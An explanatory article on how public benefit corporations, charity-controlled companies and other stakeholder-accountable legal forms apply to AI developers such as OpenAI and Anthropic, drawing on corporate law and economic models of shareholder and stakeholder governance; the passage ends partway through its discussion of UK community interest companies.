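# Public Benefit Corporations and Other Stakeholder-Accountable Companies as Developers of Advanced AI

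## What a stakeholder-accountable company is and why AI developers use the form

A stakeholder-accountable company is a business that takes money from investors and tries to make a profit, but whose directors also owe something to people who own no part of it, such as workers, customers and the public. In the United States, the best-known legal version is the public benefit corporation (PBC). Under Delaware law, a PBC's directors must balance investors' returns, the interests of people the company's conduct affects, and a public benefit stated in the company's founding document. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, are both PBCs. Each has also given at least some of the power to appoint directors to a body other than its investors, a charity in OpenAI's case and a trust in Anthropic's.

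The term "stakeholder-accountable company" covers arrangements ranging from a duty only to consider outsiders to a right for outsiders to choose directors. Telling these apart takes some knowledge of how an ordinary company works.

### The parts of a company

Founders create a corporation by filing a charter (the certificate of incorporation) with a US state. The charter fixes the company's purpose and the classes of shares it may issue. The law of that state then governs the relations between directors and shareholders, wherever the offices happen to be. For large companies the state is usually Delaware, which has a court that specialises in company disputes. In 2023 Delaware claimed 60% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies by revenue, according to Pioneers Post's *Is OpenAI impact washing by becoming a public benefit corporation?*

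Shareholders ordinarily elect a board of directors, which hires the chief executive, supervises the business and decides major questions, such as whether to issue new shares. Delaware's corporation law gives the board nearly complete authority over the company, except where the statute or the charter provides otherwise. *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2024–2025* (2025), from New York University's Grunin Center, draws attention to that exception, which matters because it lets a founder write limits on the board's power into the charter.

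Directors run the company with other people's money, so the law imposes fiduciary duties on them. They must inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care), and they must not put their own interests ahead of the interests they serve (the duty of loyalty). In a shareholder company, meaning an ordinary business corporation whose shareholders elect the directors, the directors must ultimately serve the shareholders' financial interests.

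A share usually gives its holder a claim on the company's profits and a vote in electing directors, but the charter can separate these rights. In October 2026 Mark Zuckerberg owned 13.4% of Meta but held about 60.6% of its votes because his class of shares carries extra votes, according to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares* (2026). Meta now plans another class with no votes, so that it can raise money for AI without weakening his control. A charity can use the same separation. OpenAI's nonprofit received a 26% stake in the business, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), but it has the power to appoint the directors. Asking who owns a company therefore often means asking both who has a claim on its profits and who holds the votes, and for a company with a mission the votes tend to matter more.

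### Two theories of whom a company is for

Shareholder primacy is the view that directors should run a company for the financial benefit of its shareholders. Its most famous defence is an essay that the economist Milton Friedman published in the *New York Times Magazine* in 1970. Friedman argued that an executive works for the owners, who generally want to make as much money as they can within the law and ordinary ethical custom. An executive who sacrifices profit to cut pollution further than the law requires is spending the owners' money on a cause they did not choose. (If prices rise or wages fall instead, the money comes from customers or workers.) In effect, the executive levies a tax and decides how to spend it without having been elected. On this view, legislators should deal with harm to outsiders. The argument therefore depends on adequate legislation, which is a real weakness where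 a technology changes faster than the law. It also applies to fewer companies than people often suppose, because Friedman allowed that a group might set up a corporation for some other purpose, such as running a hospital, and that its manager would then properly serve that purpose. Investors who buy into a company with a public benefit in its charter have arguably agreed to something similar.

The management scholar R. Edward Freeman gave stakeholder theory its standard form in *Strategic Management: A Stakeholder Approach* (1984). He defined a stakeholder as any group or individual that can affect, or is affected by, the company's pursuit of its aims. Much of his case was the practical argument that managers who neglect suppliers, staff or local communities run into problems they did not foresee when planning around shareholders. Later writers put more weight on the moral claim that these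 people's interests matter for their own sake. The economist Michael Jensen objected in 2001 that a manager with several goals, and no rule for trading one against another, has no goal at all. Such a manager can defend almost any decision as serving somebody's interests. Jensen's objection is strongest where directors are free to weigh stakeholders' interests but stakeholders cannot hold them accountable for the result.

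### What directors may do, must do and answer for

A social enterprise is a business that trades to advance a social or environmental purpose. The term describes an aim, which a company can pursue under almost any legal form. The Grunin Center cites an estimate of about 10 million social enterprises worldwide at the end of 2023, including 1.3 million in the United States, but adds that there are no reliable data on the legal forms they choose. The law can contribute by changing the directors' legal position, but three things often get mixed up here.

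The Grunin Center counts 32 states other than Delaware with a "constituency statute", a law that permits directors to consider stakeholders other than shareholders. Under some of these statutes, directors may consider other interests but must still serve the shareholders' interest, while others let the board decide whose interests to favour. Nevada and Texas, the two states that lawyers most often mention as alternatives to Delaware, have broad statutes. This permission protects a director who wants to delay a product for safety and fears a shareholder lawsuit, but it has no effect on a director who doesn't want to delay it.

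The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) must weigh the interests of affected people and the stated public benefit, and a board that never considered them would breach that duty. But the board decides how much weight each interest gets, as The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026) points out. Two PBCs facing the same choice could therefore make opposite decisions and both comply.

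A board is answerable if somebody can act when directors choose badly, by voting them out, suing them or forcing them to disclose what they did. A PBC's board answers mainly to its shareholders. Only they can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and according to an explainer by CNA (2026), they must hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the stock or stock worth $2 million. The same explainer notes that no law requires an independent audit of whether a PBC keeps to its mission. A member of the public injured by an AI system can sue over the injury, as with any company, but cannot sue the board for giving the public too little weight.

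The statute makes directors responsible for many people's interests but leaves enforcement to investors. Companies can add other forms of accountability. Under codetermination, employees have a legal right to elect part of the board, so directors answer directly to at least one group of stakeholders. An intermediate arrangement is to have a charity or trust appoint directors. The board then answers to a body with no profit motive of its own, but the people the company affects did not choose that body and generally cannot replace it.

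### From B Lab to Delaware

The benefit corporation grew out of a private certification program. In 2006 B Lab, a Pennsylvania nonprofit, began assessing companies on their social and environmental practices, and those that pass may call themselves certified B Corps. But certification cannot change directors' legal duties. Even if a founder had run a company for the benefit of its workers and its town for twenty years, the directors might still be obliged to sell it to the highest bidder. B Lab therefore helped write legislation for a new kind of corporation, whose directors would have to consider more than the shareholders' return. Maryland passed the first such statute in 2010.

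Delaware followed in 2013 with its own version, the PBC, and amended the law in 2020 to make conversion easier for listed companies. "Benefit corporation" is the general term for these state forms, including the PBC. By the Grunin Center's count, 41 states and the District of Columbia offered a benefit corporation by the end of 2024. Adoption had mostly stopped by then, and Mississippi's legislature had rejected the idea eight times.

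Listed PBCs are still rare, and until recently the examples were companies like the insurer Lemonade and the eyewear maker Warby Parker. Some of the most valuable companies in the world now use the form, but there is very little case law on it. When the Grunin Center published its report in 2025, it had yet to see a shareholder suit that sought to enforce a company's public benefit.

### Why AI developers took it up

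AI developers say their technology could do enormous good or enormous harm to people who will never own shares in their companies. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that Anthropic told prospective investors that year that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society" if developers were careless with it. If that is right, a board that considers only the share price ignores most of what is at stake. Developers also say that nobody can work at the frontier without vast sums of money, which is awkward to combine with the first claim because investors generally want a return.

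A pure charity addresses the first concern but not the second. Nobody may own its profits, so it cannot sell shares and depends on gifts, loans and what it earns. OpenAI started this way in 2015. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that donations would not pay for frontier models, and they set up a for-profit subsidiary, according to *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025). The sums involved support their conclusion. OpenAI's nonprofit listed expenses of $51 million in 2018, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, and another $26 billion privately.

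The need to sell shares explains why AI developers are not charities, but not why some of them are PBCs, since an ordinary shareholder company can sell shares just as well, and perhaps better. Fortune (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that raising money would "maybe be easier" for a "fully normal company"; he gave the mission as the reason for not becoming one. The Grunin Center suggests three motives for OpenAI's choice. It thinks the strongest was access to investors on conventional terms, but grants that an ordinary corporation would have offered this too. The second is protection from lawsuits by outsiders. This is an advantage mainly over OpenAI's earlier charitable structure, because outsiders cannot enforce the duties of an ordinary board either. The third is public opinion, since the form signals that a company moving from charity to business still cares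 about the public good. Compared with an ordinary corporation, then, the PBC form adds only this signal and the balancing duty itself.

The signal is credible only to the extent that the duty constrains a company that would rather ignore it. Andrew Kassoy, a co-founder of B Lab, doubted that it constrains such a company much, and Pioneers Post reports his complaint that a Delaware PBC has to account for its social impact only once every two years, using measures it chooses. Luke Fletcher, a lawyer at Bates Wells, told the same magazine that the form would require OpenAI's directors to make some attempt to limit harm, but with a weaker commitment to the mission than the nonprofit structure had.

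The history of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, supports the doubters. Musk incorporated it in Nevada as a public benefit corporation in 2023, but it dropped that status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which cites a CNBC report. The change attracted so little attention that a year later Fortune still listed xAI among the AI companies with the form. The status is a weak commitment if a company can drop it with so little notice, at least where one person controls the votes.

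As of late 2026, five large developers stand as follows:

- OpenAI is a Delaware PBC under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, a position that EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) confirmed in December.
- Anthropic is a Delaware PBC, on the Nasdaq stock exchange since November, and a trust has the power to appoint four of its seven directors.
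- Google DeepMind is a unit of Alphabet, a shareholder company.
- Meta is a shareholder company in which Zuckerberg holds most of the votes.
- xAI, which took the name SpaceXAI in July, belongs to SpaceX, a shareholder company that its *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026) describes as a Texas corporation.

A company on the list can be publicly traded and still be protected from stock market pressure if its founders control the votes. Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes when it filed to go public, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), and he or Zuckerberg could put safety ahead of profit for years without losing a board election. Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of its votes, based on figures in The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026). Concentrated votes free their holders from investor pressure but do not oblige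 them to use that freedom for anyone else's benefit. A designer who wants such an obligation has to build it into the company's structure.

### The decisions a designer faces

The first question for founders is whether an ordinary shareholder company would be enough, since it is the simplest option. Courts and investors know the form well, and its directors have more freedom to act in the interests of non-shareholders than the slogan of shareholder primacy suggests. Founders who find that freedom too limited must choose another legal form and then draft the charter. They have to decide what the company's purpose is, how precisely to word it, and what the directors owe to whom when interests conflict.

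A charter's effect depends on the people who apply it, so the choice of who appoints the board is probably the most important one. OpenAI uses a nonprofit for this, and Anthropic uses a trust. Workers, users or the public could also vote on directors, an approach with a longer record outside the AI industry than in it. Whoever appoints the directors, someone outside the board needs enough information to notice when the company breaks a promise, and the standing (the legal right to bring a claim) to act on it.

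Investors may ask for changes to the structure as a condition of investing, and a company that needs tens of billions of dollars will find it hard to refuse, so founders do well to decide early which terms they will not give up. An employee, customer or regulator judging the company once it is set up also needs evidence that companies with such a structure behave differently from companies without one, which the company's documents cannot provide.

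## Deciding whether an ordinary shareholder company would serve

The usual reason to avoid an ordinary shareholder company is that a developer of advanced AI could do far more harm than it could pay for. Economists call harm that a business does to outsiders an externality. The larger the externality, the further a board can go wrong by considering only the company's own value.

### An invented release decision

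Suppose a developer with $500 billion of assets is deciding whether to release a model. The release would earn it $2 billion but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, so on average the release leaves the world, including the company, $8 billion worse off. But the company cannot lose more than its $500 billion, so its own expected loss is $0.5 billion and its expected net gain is $1.5 billion. A board that maximises the company's value will release the model, even if its directors are careful and know the odds exactly.

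Making the company liable for all the harm it causes would not change the decision, because the $0.5 billion figure is already based on the company losing everything in a catastrophe. With weaker liability, it might keep some of its assets, which would make the release more attractive to the company. Compulsory insurance would have more effect, because if insurers charge a premium equal to the expected claim, each extra $100 billion of cover costs the developer $0.1 billion.

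| Harm the developer must cover | Its expected gain from releasing |
|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion (its own assets) | $1.5 billion |
| $0.6 trillion (assets plus $100 billion of insurance) | $1.4 billion |
| $2 trillion (assets plus $1.5 trillion of insurance) | zero |
| $10 trillion (all of it) | minus $8 billion |

The release stops being profitable only when the developer has to cover $2 trillion, four times its assets. Private insurers probably could not pay a claim that large. A government could back the insurance policy or charge the developer a fee equal to the expected harm, but then an official would have to estimate the probability of harm, here 1 in 1,000.

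Regulation works even when the harm exceeds what the company could pay. Suppose $600 million of extra testing would cut the chance of catastrophe to 1 in 10,000. The tests would save the company only $450 million in expected losses, so it would skip them. But they would reduce the expected harm by $9 billion and make the release worthwhile for society as a whole, so a regulator who knew this would require them.

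Regulation still leaves the harms that regulators don't know about, can't reach or haven't yet written a rule for. If a developer's staff find a dangerous flaw a week before launch, the company decides what to do, whatever the law says. A different company structure might correct this part of the problem, which is larger where developers understand their products much better than officials do.

A company's structure can change whose losses the directors count, but it does little to improve their estimates of risk. In this example, the release breaks even for society if the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 5,000. Directors who sincerely put the chance at 1 in 10,000 would release the model whether they served shareholders or all of humanity.

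### What shareholders might want

An ordinary board could refuse the release too. When Martin Shkreli's company Turing raised the price of the drug Daraprim fifty-fold, he said that Delaware law obliged him to maximise his shareholders' return. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Hart and Zingales (2017) think he was wrong, since he could have justified keeping the old price by arguing that public anger at an increase would damage the company. The business judgment rule, under which courts defer to directors' business decisions, defeats most lawsuits against boards that neither enrich themselves nor announce that they are ignoring value. A board that turned down $2 billion to avoid a small chance of ruin would therefore face little legal risk.

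Hart and Zingales disagree with Friedman about whether an ordinary shareholder company would want to turn the money down. They accept that directors should serve the shareholders, but point out that shareholders are ordinary people who care about more than money. Someone who pays extra for an electric car may well want the companies in their pension fund to pollute less.

Friedman would say that the company should make the money and let shareholders spend it on good causes. This works for charitable gifts, because a shareholder's donation does as much good as the company's. It fails when the same act produces both the profit and the harm, and nobody can cheaply undo the harm afterwards. In Hart and Zingales's example, Walmart sells high-capacity gun magazines, and a shareholder concerned about mass shootings would do better to stop the sales than to donate the dividends to gun control. The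 shareholders in the hypothetical release decision are in a similar position, because no use of $1.5 billion would make up for a $10 trillion catastrophe.

In their model a company chooses between a "clean" action and a "dirty" one that earns more but does damage *d* to outsiders. Each shareholder gives that damage a weight λ between 0 (indifference) and 1 (as much concern for outsiders' money as for one's own). A shareholder with a vote chooses clean if

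λ > (dirty profit − clean profit) / *d*.

If the dirty action earns $150 and does $60 of damage while the clean one earns $100, a shareholder prefers the clean one only if λ exceeds 50/60, or five-sixths. In the AI example, refusing the release costs the company $1.5 billion in expectation and spares outsiders $9.5 billion, so a λ of about 0.16 is enough for a shareholder to vote against the release. When the harm to outsiders is this much larger than the company's gain, even shareholders who care only a little about outsiders would choose correctly if they were given a vote.

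Hart and Zingales describe how a company can end up dirty against the wishes of most of its owners, which they call "amoral drift". Suppose a company is worth $100 if it is run clean and $150 if it is run dirty. A bidder who plans to run it dirty offers $120. Each small shareholder reasons that one decision to sell won't determine the outcome, feels no responsibility for it, and takes the $120. The process doesn't run in reverse, because a bidder who paid $150 for a dirty company and cleaned it up would own something worth $100. Takeover defences and Delaware case law have made such bids rare, but some drift probably continues wherever directors and fund managers believe that the law requires them to maximise value.

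Their remedy is to let shareholders vote on the broad lines of policy. *Why Companies Shouldn't Maximize Only Profits*, a Chicago Booth summary of the research, adds that a vote guards against managers who pursue their own causes, since the owners have to agree. Hart and Zingales's later paper, *The New Corporate Governance* (2022), points to a sharp rise in shareholder pressure on environmental and social issues, some of it for actions that may lower a company's market value. This is some evidence that λ is above zero for many investors.

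So the argument undermines Friedman's view without giving founders a reason to adopt the PBC form. Hart and Zingales doubted that benefit corporations would achieve much, because courts that rarely second-guess a board on profit will find it even harder to judge whether a board has neglected a mission. Hart and Zingales would be satisfied with an ordinary company that holds regular shareholder votes.

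For an AI developer, though, shareholder voting has limits. Shareholders could adopt a general rule, such as no release without outside testing, but they can't vote on how to handle a flaw that staff found last week and that the company has good reason to keep secret. Where a founder holds most of the votes, as at Meta, the outcome depends on the founder's λ.

Competition complicates the choice further, because a dirty rival that takes a clean company's market may do more damage than the clean company would have done. Hart and Zingales leave open whether it is acceptable to do harm that others would do anyway. An AI developer faces the same question whatever its legal form.

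### Giving up profit to win trust

Some founders go further and give up the right to the profits. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) ask in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* why even a selfish founder might do this. Their answer applies to goods whose quality buyers can't enforce in court, such as child care. Parents pay in advance, and the owner can then hire cheaper, less competent staff.

In the model, the entrepreneur collects the price first and chooses the quality *q* afterwards. Higher quality costs more to produce, but the entrepreneur loses an amount *b*, in reputation or conscience, for each unit by which quality falls short. The owner of a for-profit firm keeps every dollar saved, so the owner raises quality only until one more unit would cost *b* to produce. The founder of a nonprofit can spend the savings only on perquisites such as better offices and shorter hours. If a dollar of these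 is worth only *d* to the founder, with *d* less than 1, the founder gains less from lowering quality and raises it until one more unit would cost *b/d*. Buyers foresee the higher quality and pay the nonprofit more.

An invented example shows when this is worth doing. Suppose quality *q* costs *q*²/2 dollars, *b* is $1, and perquisites are worth half their price. The for-profit owner delivers quality 1, which sells for $2, and the nonprofit founder delivers quality 2, which sells for $4. The nonprofit earns $2, worth $1 to its founder. The for-profit owner earns $1.50 but loses $1 in reputation or conscience, leaving 50 cents. A selfish founder therefore chooses the nonprofit. If both prices were $6 higher, the nonprofit founder would get the equivalent of $4 and the for-profit owner $6.50, so a selfish founder would choose the for-profit. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable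 firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit, which fits an industry where the first large charity ended up with a for-profit business.

The model applies only partly to AI. Buyers find safety hard to check, and customers, donors or staff might trust a developer more if nobody could keep the money saved by skimping on it. But the mechanism depends on buyers paying more for quality, and in the release example most of the harm falls on people who bought nothing, so prices don't reflect their preferences.

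Glaeser and Shleifer's argument also depends on the ban on distributing profits. A PBC has no such ban, so its owners keep the full reward for cutting corners and the argument doesn't support using one. Even a nonprofit's commitment holds only if the founder can't later convert the firm to a for-profit and take the money.

Reputation may assure customers of quality without requiring the founder to give up for-profit status. Vlassopoulos (2009), in *Quality, Reputation and the Choice of Organizational Form*, extended the model to repeated dealings and found that founders prefer for-profit status where they can sustain a reputation. This is encouraging for ordinary product quality, because customers notice a decline and leave. But it offers little reassurance about a one-time catastrophe, because a careless developer can look the same as a careful one for years beforehand.

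Nonprofits have a weakness too, because removing the profit motive leaves room for motives other than the public good. In *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, Glaeser (2002) observes that nonprofit managers answer only to boards that rarely answer to anyone outside. He expects many nonprofits to become like workers' cooperatives, run largely for the benefit of their staff.

### Choosing managers who care about both

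*Profit with purpose?* (Besley and Ghatak, 2017) makes the most direct economic case for a company that pursues both profit and a purpose. It assumes that nobody can measure the social benefit, so no bonus scheme can reward a manager for producing it. Founders can either fix the mission in advance, as profit or purpose, or leave it flexible and pick a manager who cares about both.

Suppose a developer regularly has to decide whether to delay a product for safety work. In half the cases, a delay costs the company $1 million and spares outsiders $5 million of harm. In the other half, it costs the company $4 million and spares outsiders $1 million. Compared with never delaying, always delaying produces a combined net gain of $4 million half the time and a net loss of $3 million the other half, for an average gain of $0.5 million per decision. A manager who can tell the cases apart, and who cares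 about the company's money and the outsiders' equally, delays only in the first kind of case, for an average gain of $2 million per decision.

The flexible company therefore depends on its manager's motives. A manager who secretly cares only about profit brings the average back to zero, and the founder may not notice, since nobody can measure the harm avoided. Besley and Ghatak rely on selection to prevent this, with founders and managers pairing up according to how much they care about the mission. That is plausible for a small firm whose founder hires the manager, but less so for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that will outlast its founders, where the outcome depends on who chooses their successors.

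Concern for stakeholders can also make a company more valuable. *Stakeholder Capitalism, Corporate Governance and Firm Value* (Allen, Carletti and Marquez, 2007) compares companies that care about employees and suppliers with companies that care only about shareholders. Economies made up of the first kind have higher prices and lower output, and their companies can be worth more, so some companies would choose to care about stakeholders out of self-interest. Consumers, who are also stakeholders, pay the higher prices. The interests of a company's staff and those of the public can diverge, and they may diverge a good deal in an AI developer whose employees own shares.

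### The trouble with several goals

In *Corporate Governance*, Tirole (2001) identifies three obstacles to running a company for all its stakeholders. The first is a shortage of what he calls pledgeable income, the part of a company's earnings that it can credibly promise to investors. If directors may spend earnings on other groups, investors will supply less capital. The second is deadlock when groups with opposed interests share control. The third is the lack of a clear mission. A manager who works for shareholders can be judged daily by the share price, but there is no comparable measure for one who balances many interests, so a board can't easily reward good balancing or prove bad balancing.

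Deadlock is unlikely to be a problem for a PBC whose shareholders alone elect the board. The worry about capital looks weaker now that Anthropic has raised more than $100 billion as a PBC. Investors may have decided that the duty to other people was harmless or would seldom bind. The lack of a score is harder to dismiss. This is Jensen's old objection with an explanation added, and the balancing duty doesn't supply a score. A founder can reduce the problem by setting a limit instead of a second goal, such as "No release before outside testers have finished." A board can check whether managers have followed that rule, and managers can still pursue profit within it.

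Tirole accepted that shareholder value biases decisions, and he looked at other ways of protecting people who have no control over the company. These include covenants (contractual promises), exit options (the ability to leave), and flat claims (claims worth about the same however the company does). A bank that lends to an AI developer can have all of these, but a member of the public has no contract with the developer, can't escape a worldwide accident, and has no claim that a catastrophe would leave untouched. In *Jean Tirole's Core Contradiction of Corporate Governance*, the economist William Black (2017) quotes Tirole as admitting that economists implicitly assume that strong contracts or laws protect everyone except the investors. In the release example, this assumption is off by $9.5 billion.

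The lawyers Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) make a different objection in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*. They argue that relying on corporate leaders to look after stakeholders is worse than useless. Leaders' pay and careers depend largely on shareholders, so they have little reason to protect anyone else beyond the point where it pays the company. Promising to do so also gives them an excuse when shareholders complain about poor results, so in practice they may be accountable to no one. Bebchuk and Tallarita also fear that such promises delay laws that would protect people properly. In an earlier version of the article, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020) urge even readers who care deeply about stakeholders to reject the idea. They support the argument with studies of how executives have used their discretion.

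Two parts of this critique are in tension. If incentives tie executives so closely to shareholders that they will never help outsiders, a little more discretion can't hurt shareholders much, but if the discretion is wide enough to hurt shareholders, a well-motivated executive could use it to help outsiders. Which of these happens depends on who the executive is and who can remove them, which is where Besley and Ghatak's argument applies. Bebchuk and Tallarita's case is strongest against a company that adopts a public purpose but still has its board elected by shareholders, as a PBC with no further safeguards does. It is weaker where a body without shares appoints the directors, though that body may be equally unaccountable.

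Their preference for legislation has the same weakness as Friedman's, because founders have to choose a structure before adequate laws exist. Still, the fear of delay suggests judging a company that advertises its public purpose by whether it supports binding rules on its own conduct or offers the purpose as a substitute for them.

### Open Global Investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the most ambitious case for developing AI in something close to an ordinary company. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI capable enough to transform the economy and national security. People and governments all over the world could buy shares in these companies, which would operate under rules set by the host government. The main alternatives he considers are a nationalised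 American programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and a joint international laboratory like CERN in physics.

He sketches an "AGI Corp" listed in the United States. Foreign states, including rivals, could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Charities set up to benefit humanity would ideally hold a significant stake. The US government could still forbid a dangerous product or halt development, but it would promise not to nationalise the company or tax away its profits. To make that promise believable, AGI Corp might place data centres in several countries, and foreign governments might hold keys that, used together, could shut down the American data centres if the US government seized them.

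Bostrom gives three reasons for the model. Property and company law are old and well tested, so they may hold up under strain better than an institution created for the purpose. Wide ownership gives powerful people, including those in rival countries, a stake in the project's success and less reason to race against it or sabotage it. The model could also start at once, because it is close to what already exists.

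Bostrom also argues that shareholder ownership is fairer than it looks. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's people, so a nationalised US project would exclude the other 95.8%. On the Gini index, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything, he puts such a project at about 0.96, even if all Americans shared in it equally. He puts world share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92, which is only a small improvement and still very unequal. Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but argues that they would have even less under the realistic alternatives.

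The index measures wealth, however, and votes can be far more concentrated. Bostrom's illustration includes ordinary shares with one vote each and special shares, some of them for founders, with 1,000 each. If special shares made up 1% of the total and ordinary shares the rest, the special shareholders would cast about 91% of the votes. He says both profits and votes should ideally be spread widely, but the founders of today's developers have shown little wish to spread the votes. Critics also dislike the prospect of a vast windfall for founders and early investors who, in the critics' view, helped create the danger. Under the model, governments could tax part of the windfall, but not so heavily that the tax amounted to confiscation.

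The measures that protect AGI Corp from seizure might also protect it from justified intervention. A government will find it harder to stop a reckless company if the data centres and the model are abroad. Rival countries may also not be satisfied with shares. Bostrom expects countries such as China to continue their own projects, perhaps with less urgency.

The proposal does little by itself to address the hypothetical release. AGI Corp would gain $1.5 billion by going ahead, and Bostrom leaves it mostly to governments to prevent such harm. But he also thinks that if AI advances very quickly, regulators working at their usual pace will fall behind, and much will depend on the values and competence of the people in key positions. He suggests regular meetings with a government task force, or officials stationed inside the company.

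Bostrom allows that AGI Corp could be a PBC instead of an ordinary shareholder company, which he thinks would give directors more room to put the public good ahead of profit. An ordinary listed company would struggle, for example, to tell analysts that it had given up billions because there was a 40% chance that its models were conscious. But he is too optimistic about enforcement. He lists lawsuits by foreign governments among the checks on a PBC that neglects its mission, but a government could sue only if it held enough shares in the company. His preference for tested institutions is a stronger argument against a purpose-built trust than against a PBC with an elected board, because such a PBC is close to an ordinary company.

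## Choosing the legal form

A company's legal form determines who receives the surplus (income left after costs), who elects the board, and whose interests the directors must weigh. Some forms also lock the company's assets to its purpose, so nobody can later take them for private gain. All of this affects how much money outsiders will put in, and a developer of frontier models needs billions. The table compares nine arrangements as they usually work, though charters can change many of the details.

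| Form | Who receives the surplus | Who elects the board | Whose interests directors must weigh | Assets locked to the purpose? | Outside capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder company with a purpose clause | Shareholders | Shareholders | Shareholders', within the stated purpose | No | No legal limit |
| Delaware PBC | Shareholders | Shareholders, unless the charter gives the right to someone else | Shareholders, people materially affected, the named public benefit | No | No legal limit; Anthropic has raised over $100 billion |
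| Benefit corporation under the model act, including Nevada's | Shareholders | Shareholders | Shareholders, workers, customers, society at large | No | No legal limit |
| Charity alone | Nobody; it stays in the charity | Usually the existing directors | The charitable purpose | Yes | Gifts, grants and loans |
| Charity owning a company | The charity and investors, by stake | The charity | Depends on the company's own form | Only what the charity itself holds | Billions, if investors accept having little say |
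| UK community interest company | Private shareholders get at most 35% of profits; the rest serves the community | Members (shareholders or guarantors) | The company's members, while its activities benefit the community | Yes, permanently | Loans, and shares with capped dividends |
| French *société à mission* | Shareholders | Shareholders | The company's own interest, its social and environmental effects, its stated mission | No | No legal limit |
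| Foundation-owned company | The foundation and other shareholders, by stake | Mainly the foundation | Depends on national company law | Often the foundation's controlling shares, but not the company's assets | Billions, through shares with few votes |
| Cooperative | Members, by use or work | Members, usually with one vote each | The members | Sometimes, in part | Members' money, loans, some non-voting shares |

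Founders can combine several of these, as OpenAI does by placing a PBC under a charity.

### A purpose clause or a special statute

Most charters let a company do anything lawful, but founders can narrow this, for example by ruling out weapons work. Lawyers call such tailoring "private ordering", and according to the Grunin Center, some Delaware companies have preferred it to a special legal form. A 2024 Delaware decision, *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, lends this approach some support. A Meta shareholder argued that the directors should consider how the company's conduct affects its shareholders' other investments. The court held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company, but suggested that Meta could have chosen a different rule through its charter or its choice of legal form.

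A purpose clause works best as a prohibition. It helps less when a profitable act falls within the purpose but harms outsiders, because the directors of a shareholder company still owe their loyalty to the shareholders. Delaware has a safe harbour for directors who give up some profit to protect other people, but it covers only PBCs. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter expressly leaves the law for other corporations unchanged.

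PBC status also imposes few requirements. The company mainly has to name a public benefit, report on it to shareholders at least every two years, and state its status in the heading of its charter and in notices of shareholder meetings. Its directors get the balancing duty and the safe harbour. The statute doesn't limit dividends or the price at which investors may sell their shares, which is a major reason investors have been so comfortable with it.

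Many other states follow a model act that B Lab drafted, which requires a company to pursue a *general* public benefit, roughly a positive effect on society and the environment as a whole. Nevada's *NRS 78B.140* (2017) takes this approach and makes a specific benefit optional. *NRS 78B.150* (2017) requires directors to consider how their decisions affect shareholders, customers, the community, and the workers of the company and its suppliers. *NRS 78B.090* bars a company from limiting these rules in its charter. Nevada also calls for an annual benefit report, and the Illinois General Assembly has provided for a "benefit director", a board member with special responsibility for the public benefit. But like Delaware law, the model act doesn't let outsiders sue a company for neglecting its mission, as Penn State's *Benefit Corporations* points out.

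The model act's breadth could help an AI developer, because a risk that nobody foresaw when drafting the charter would still count against the general benefit. Delaware law provides much of this breadth, since it also requires directors to balance the interests of everyone the company materially affects. Investors' familiarity with Delaware's courts and general corporation law probably matters more to a company raising billions than the differences in wording. xAI, which was under Nevada's stricter rules, gave up the form after little more than a year.

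France's *société à mission* ("company with a mission"), which dates from a 2019 law, also leaves dividends and board elections unchanged. The company writes a purpose and social and environmental objectives into its articles, and a committee that includes at least one employee monitors its progress. An independent body then checks the results, which American law doesn't require. The status doesn't protect managers from shareholders, though. The food company Danone adopted it in June 2020, and by March 2021 its board, under pressure from activist investors, had removed the chief executive who championed it.

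### A charity, alone or with a company

A charity offers the strongest asset lock because it is barred from distributing its profits. It can still become very rich, and *Public Benefit and Private Profit* (Jones, 2025) gives Harvard as an example.

The rule became a problem for OpenAI when its research started to succeed. According to Jones, potential donors began investing in for-profit competitors instead, and each new advance cost more than the last. The founders had pledged $1 billion in total, but by 2024 OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in one year, according to an analysis Jones cites. So a charity suits work that donors can pay for, such as testing other developers' models, but would struggle to train its own frontier models.

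It can, however, control a company that does. Nonprofit hospitals that needed private capital pressed for this arrangement, and since 1998 the US tax authorities have allowed a charity to share a business with investors if the business continues to serve the charitable purpose. Jones doubts that such partnerships last, because he expects investors to tolerate the mission while capital is plentiful and to push against it when capital is scarce. Something like this happened at OpenAI. Jones predicted that the charity would give up its charitable status and become a PBC, but it remained a charity and kept the power to appoint the company's board.

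Founders who start with a charity can't simply fold it into a company later, because Delaware forbids a nonprofit corporation without shares to merge with a PBC. To move the charity's assets into a business, they have to sell or exchange them, and state officials are then likely to ask whether the charity received a fair price.

### The community interest company

The United Kingdom's community interest company (CIC) is a form in between. It is a limited company whose activities must benefit a community, which can be the whole population. It can issue shares and pay its directors, but it has a permanent asset lock and, if private investors hold its shares, a dividend cap.

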